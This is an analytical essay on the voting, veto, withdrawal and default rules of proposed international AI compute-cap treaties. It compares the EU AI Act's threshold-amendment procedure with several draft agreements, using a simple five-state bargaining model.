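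An earlier version of the study by Daßler and colleagues contains a simple model of this restraint. The weak states gain some amount from the organisation's initial policies. The stronger group can then adopt a new policy that benefits it by x and leaves the weak states worse off by x. If the weak states have a veto, x is zero. If they have neither a veto nor a right to leave, only the stronger group's own norms limit x. If they can leave freely, x can be no larger than their initial gain, because they would leave if they lost more.

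A veto preserves everything the weak states gained at the start, while a right to leave only ensures that they end up no worse off than if they had never joined. No state leaves in the model, so Daßler and colleagues warn against concluding that an unused exit clause has no effect.

The percentages fit this account but don't prove it. Four in ten unanimity organisations have an exit clause although their members already have vetoes, and more than four in ten one-state-one-vote organisations have no such clause. Founders who choose majority voting may also differ in other ways from those who choose unanimity. It is also unclear whether exit clauses cause departures. The earlier version suggested that they might make leaving more likely in the long run, but the later summary reports that they do not.

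Daßler and colleagues cite the legal scholar Laurence Helfer for the view that a right to leave is harmless where members share benefits that outsiders cannot enjoy, but undermines cooperation on public goods, which benefit everyone. A compute cap would be a public good if it reduced a danger to the whole world. Its drafters might need majority voting to keep the cap up to date, and an exit clause to persuade reluctant states to accept majority voting, but that clause would make the cap easier to escape.

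As one remedy, Daßler and colleagues suggest a special penalty for powerful members that leave. In the lapsed-cap example, E stays at 25 because it would lose three steps by leaving. If the penalty were four steps, E would also stay at 24, and A could propose the cap it wants. But E has to sign the treaty first, and it might refuse because it would see that the penalty was meant to keep it in at a lower cap.

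Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not lead to an organisation's death, and that when economically powerful states leave, the organisation often reforms or the state returns. Withdrawal by a founding member, however, can speed an organisation's death. The first members of a compute treaty would probably include the states with the most chips, so some states could be both powerful and founders, and the two findings suggest opposite outcomes if one of them left.

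### Paying a state to stay, or making it costly to leave

The other parties can also change E's choice with money or with threats about something else. The Montreal Protocol used both. When its parties met in London in 1990, China and India had not joined, and either could have built a large industry around the chemicals that members were phasing out. The parties set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, a provision aimed mainly at China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, which gave them another reason to join.

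Linking one issue to another works in a similar way. Japan killed 5,519 whales in the 1985–86 season under its objection to the whaling ban, according to Statista. It withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to revoke its access to American fishing grounds. IWMC, a pro-whaling group, also attributes the withdrawal to political deals with the United States. Norway stopped its commercial hunt when the United States threatened sanctions on its seafood.

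Neither concession ended whaling. Japan turned to research permits, and Norway later resumed commercial hunting under the objection it had never withdrawn. US pressure had discouraged one legal route but left others open. A state that used chip exports as leverage over a compute cap would likewise have to consider whether its target could still get computing power by renting it, smuggling chips or making them domestically.

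Payments are more promising for keeping a state in the treaty than for buying votes. When D and E wanted to buy the votes of B and C for a looser cap, the compensation used up everything D and E gained. Under the cap of 26, however, E will leave the treaty because leaving sets it back only one step. If E leaves and trains at 28, A, B and C each end up two steps worse off than if it had stayed. E needs compensation worth one step to stay. If A, B and C split that, each pays a third of a step to avoid losing two. This is also better for them than loosening the cap to 27, which would leave each of them a full step worse off.

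Each of the three would still prefer the other two to pay. D would see that threatening to leave had earned E a payment, and might make the same threat. Annual payments also depend on the payers keeping their word, which nobody can enforce either. Maggi and Morelli found that transfers make majority voting sustainable for less patient governments, but that unanimity remains the best sustainable rule when governments care little enough about the future.

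The treaty should also keep side payments out of votes on the cap, where they would strengthen the proposer. The Montreal parties gave their fund its own budget and used a separate procedure to tighten the cuts. A compute treaty could do the same by fixing the size of the payments and who qualifies for them before anyone proposes a new cap.

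## What AI laws and draft treaties say happens after disagreement

The European Union has a compute threshold in force and a written procedure for changing it. Its AI Act places extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is not a cap, since developers may train larger models if they meet those duties. But the EU, like the parties to a treaty, still needs a rule for what happens when people disagree about the threshold.

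### The AI Act's threshold

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in that category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without the full legislative process. Under Article 51, it "shall adopt" such acts "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, although better algorithms are arguably a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware a reason to raise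 it.

Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts a delegated act to change the threshold, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. The change takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of the governments in the Council. The existing threshold applies during that period, and it stays in place if an objection succeeds or the Commission never proposes a change.

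This is a silence rule with a single proposer. The Commission's decision alone is enough for silence to start counting as consent, whereas the shipping rules require a vote first.

Suppose the five states start with a threshold of 25, as in the EU, and it takes three objections to stop a change. A and B object to anything looser, but C objects only above 27, because it is no worse off at 27 than at 25. The Commission can therefore choose any number from 25 to 27. If it is content with 25, the threshold stays there even though C, D and E would all prefer 26, because they can only ask the Commission to act.

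### Two years of requests

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question out of a wider reform of the EU's digital rules.

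In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold reflected the technology of 2023, and tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

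The EU then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package changed Article 97 to cover some new powers, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable a week later. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed recent technological developments on 18 November, but Uuk's (2026) summary of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no change to the threshold. As far as the public record shows, the Commission has not adopted a delegated act on the threshold.

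The Commission may have delayed because it is content with the number, or because it expects an objection to any change. Bertuzzi sees a tension between keeping the law up to date and keeping it predictable. A company planning a large training run presumably wants to know months ahead which rules will apply.

Leaving the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold unchanged has widened its reach. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed it by 2025, starting with GPT-4. As training runs grow, the threshold covers more developers each year, so delay hurts those who want a higher one. For those who worry about capable models below the threshold, the Commission can classify such models one at a time, and Article 97's objection period does not apply to those decisions. A fixed cap in a treaty would not offer that remedy.

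Developers also have some influence over whether they fall above or below the threshold. An open letter that Uuk summarises argues that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as compute use. Until the EU can do so, a developer slightly above the threshold could gain as much from reporting a low compute figure as from a higher threshold.

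Parliament and the Council can each also revoke the Commission's authority to change the threshold, but revocation does not affect acts already in force. If the Commission moved the threshold to 10²⁶ and Parliament later regretted letting the change through, revocation would keep it at 10²⁶ until legislators amended the law itself. The authority also renews automatically every five years, starting in August 2029, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months earlier. If either did, the threshold would stay where the last act had set it.

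### A council of two

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN in late November 2026. Uuk also reports that the United States opposes international regulation, and that the EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for a body to monitor AI safety.

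Rules on changing a global cap must therefore be sought in drafts by researchers. Scher and colleagues published theirs in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, since many of those models already exceed 10²⁴ and developers have released the weights of many.

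The agreement would have an Executive Council, on which the United States and China would decide by consensus, and a technical body under a Director-General. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues wanted few parties to have a say over changes so that the agreement could respond quickly. They expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join the council later. Each new member could then keep the old cap in place, unless the existing members would already block any change it opposed.

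The remaining parties would have very little say. They could recommend amendments to the main text, but the council would not have to adopt them. Any amendment it did adopt would take effect for all parties, which very few environmental treaties allow.

Scher and colleagues correctly argue that the consensus rule makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax its thresholds, but the rule also makes them harder to tighten. The technical body would test new models to see whether the thresholds need to change. If the tests showed that the 10²⁴ threshold had become dangerous, either council member could still block a lower one.

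### Approval or the absence of a veto

The draft is unclear about whether an ordinary change to the cap needs the council's approval or stands unless vetoed. In Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes, and if the council cannot reach consensus, "the proposed changes are not adopted". This suggests that nothing changes until both members approve. But Article XIV lets the technical body change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", and the notes to Article III describe decisions that must survive a veto by any member. On that reading, a new cap stands unless it is vetoed. MIRI's summary also describes the technical body as updating thresholds subject to a veto.

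If both members always act on their preferences, the two readings give the same result, because a member that would refuse approval would also use its veto. They differ when a member does nothing. A government might privately accept a tighter cap but not want its own hardliners to see it vote for one. If the change takes effect unless vetoed, that government can stay silent and let the cap fall, but if the change needs approval, its silence keeps the old cap. In 2025, several states at the International Maritime Organization similarly postponed a decision they did not want to oppose openly.

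Article III also sets no deadline for the veto. Under the EU's rules a change is safe from veto after three months, and under the shipping rules after ten. Without a deadline, a member might let a new cap through and then veto it two years later, after a change of government, so developers could not rely on a looser cap, nor inspectors on a tighter one. Requiring a veto within, say, 60 days would solve this problem, and the drafters would also have to settle which reading they mean.

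### Day 31 of an emergency change

The Director-General may change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Suppose the five states copied this rule, with A and E as the two council members, and the Director-General lowered the cap from 26 to 25. On day 31, A wants to keep the new cap because it loses 1 at 25 and 2 at 26. E loses 3 at 25 and 2 at 26, so it refuses, and the cap returns to 26. If the Director-General had instead raised the cap to 27, A would have refused. In each case, the member that prefers the old cap can restore it alone.

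The drafters could have reversed this by letting the change stand unless both members rejected it.

| Emergency change | Ends on day 31 unless both approve | Stands unless both reject |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 25 | Returns to 26, because E refuses | Stays at 25, because A protects it |
| 26 to 27 | Returns to 26, because A refuses | Stays at 27, because E protects it |

Under the reversed rule, the member that likes the change gets its way, but the Director-General gains even more. A would protect any cap from 22 to 26, since none of them is worse for A than 26, and E would protect any cap from 26 to 30. The Director-General could therefore permanently move the cap to any number from 22 to 30. Neither government is likely to give an official that much power, and if they did, they would fight hard over who got the job.

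The draft's rule avoids this, but it also ends emergency cuts that most states want. Suppose an accident lowers every state's ideal point by two steps, so that E wants exactly 26. A, B, C and D all prefer 25, but the cut ends on day 31 because E sits on the council and B, C and D have no vote. A larger scare might bring E's ideal point down to 25. Even then, E might refuse a cut it could not reverse without A's agreement, unless the council approved the cut for a fixed period, which Article III does not prevent.

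A cut that lapsed on day 31 would delay a large training run by only about a month, and such runs can last for months. It would be more useful for stopping a nearly finished run while the two governments talked.

The emergency rule also fits poorly with the rule for ordinary changes. If an ordinary change stands unless someone vetoes it, an ordinary cut to a threshold would remain in force when the council did nothing, but an emergency cut would end. A Director-General who wanted a lasting cut would then do better to start both procedures on the same day.

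Article III also does not specify whether a member can veto an emergency change during the 30 days. The general veto covers the technical body's decisions and lists no exception. If the veto applies, the member that prefers the old cap can end the change on the first day. If it does not, nothing stops the Director-General from reissuing the change on day 31. The council can recall the Director-General, but if that takes consensus, the member that favors the repeated cuts can block the recall.

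The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, presumably also by consensus. If the United States and China could not agree on a candidate, the post would be empty, and Article III provides for no acting head. A member that feared emergency cuts could therefore prevent them by blocking every candidate.

### Where one member can tighten alone

Disagreement has a different effect on training runs just below the draft's cap. Every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, and either may refuse. The draft does not list grounds for refusal.

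If the Director-General cuts the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ and the cut lapses after 30 days, the member that wanted the cut can still tell its inspectors to reject every run above 10²³. In practice, the limit would be whatever the stricter of the two governments chose, down to 10²². Either member can tighten the cap alone within this range, but both must agree to loosen it.

Such an arrangement fits Scher and colleagues' view that a threshold that is too loose does far more damage than one that is too tight. It would also give each government power over everyone else's research. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A slightly larger run at a university in Brazil or India would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. In a trade dispute, either government could stop all such work worldwide by withholding its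 signature, then offer to let it resume in exchange for an unrelated concession.

The other member could retaliate, since its inspectors have the same power. The threat of retaliation might discourage refusals, or actual retaliation might stop all training above 10²² until the dispute ended. Drafters who wanted to keep the protection without giving members this leverage could require inspectors to state safety grounds for a refusal and let the technical body overrule any refusal made without them.

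Several other provisions favour caution. Runs above 10²² may only use methods on an approved list, so a new method stays forbidden until the technical body adds it. If the technical body orders a run to pause, the run stays paused until the body deems it safe. Selling chip-making equipment to another party requires council consensus, so one member can block the sale.

### Violations, force and withdrawal

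Disagreement about whether a state has broken the rules could instead block enforcement. The council determines whether there was a violation and can then require more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. If that determination takes consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The council also approves challenge inspections, short-notice visits that any party can request, so a council member might be able to keep inspectors away from its own facilities. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having the two governments verify each other's conduct through their own intelligence services.

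The use of force has the most permissive default in the draft. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "protective actions" without the council's prior permission. These include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. But a council member that had ordered the strike could presumably veto that finding, so its action would stand.

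These rules affect bargaining over the cap because they let the two members act when a vote fails. A government that could not get a tighter cap might argue that a rival's run below the cap still breached Article I, which forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. As in Voeten's model, the ability to act alone could win that government a better agreement, but a rival that doubted the threat might refuse to concede, causing a conflict that neither side wanted.

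The agreement is designed to discourage withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. If this worked, E could no longer get a looser cap by threatening to leave and train at 28, because it would have no large clusters to train on. But a state determined to leave might keep its chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

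The drafters mention stronger options that they left out of the text. One is hardware that stops working unless several parties keep renewing its licence, which is a lapse rule applied to chips. This would penalise leaving without anyone having to seize equipment, but it would also let a single licensor shut down another state's AI industry by refusing to renew.

### Majority votes and silence

MIRI researchers also helped to produce another treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the same 30-day emergency power, but it handles disagreement very differently.

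| | Scher and colleagues | The book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council |
| Emergency change after 30 days | Ends unless the members agree to keep it | Ends unless a majority votes to keep it |
| Amendment to the main text | Consensus of the council | No party may vote against it |
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden until both inspectors approve | Approved if the agency is silent for 30 days |

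The 15 members have one vote each and no veto. The Director-General must first seek consensus on a change, but after 24 hours a majority of those present and voting decides. Eight votes are enough if all members attend, and six are enough at the minimum attendance of ten. A new cap could therefore pass even if the United States and China both voted against it.

In the five-state example, majority voting would produce more sensible results for the emergency cut from 26 to 25. In normal times, C, D and E would end it on day 31. After the accident, four states would vote to keep it because a simple majority could undo it later.

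But only the technical staff, through the Director-General, has an explicit right to propose changes to the thresholds. A Director-General who preferred 25 could therefore leave it in place after the scare by proposing nothing. Recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds of the votes, so a council majority of eight or nine that wanted the old cap back might be unable to restore it. The text would be safer if any council member could propose a return to the previous number.

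Majority voting also makes caps hard to enforce, because nobody could easily make the two governments with the strongest AI industries obey caps they had voted against. Scher and colleagues thought that any viable agreement must include both countries and that decision-making power should reflect this. A council of two is easier to block, but any cap it adopts has the consent of the states best able to ignore it.

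The website's rule for amendments is much stricter than its rule for the cap. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, any party can propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and all of them must accept it "with no negative votes". An amendment that the council recommends counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Even a small state can therefore block any change to the voting rules on its own, but it cannot do the same for a change to the FLOP cap.

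If the council does not recommend an amendment, the wording leaves unclear whether a party's silence counts as acceptance. "Accepted by all" suggests that every party must actively accept, while "no negative votes" suggests that it is enough that none objects. The difference matters with nearly 200 possible parties, because in shipping even a two-thirds requirement for explicit acceptance stalled routine amendments.

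If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* treats a training run as approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. An understaffed agency would let runs through if it missed its deadlines without sending a notice. An agency that wanted to block a run without refusing it could keep sending notices, and the developer could appeal only through its government, to the Director-General or the council. The rule therefore mainly protects developers against an agency that doesn't respond at all.

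### A ban without an agency and a pause that needs a decision

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) makes a ban above an agreed amount of compute the treaty's main provision and leaves the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations. If those negotiations failed, the parties would presumably still be bound by the ban, but they would have no common body to check compliance or propose a new limit.

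*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would require rigorous oversight of developers above a threshold, without banning larger runs outright. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a mid-sized run cannot start while one inspector has doubts. But if a pause under the conditional treaty requires the institutes to agree that the risks are unacceptable, a run that has started would continue while they argued. One added sentence could change that by requiring development to stop whenever a set number of institutes asked for a review, and letting it resume after a fixed period unless the network voted to extend the pause.
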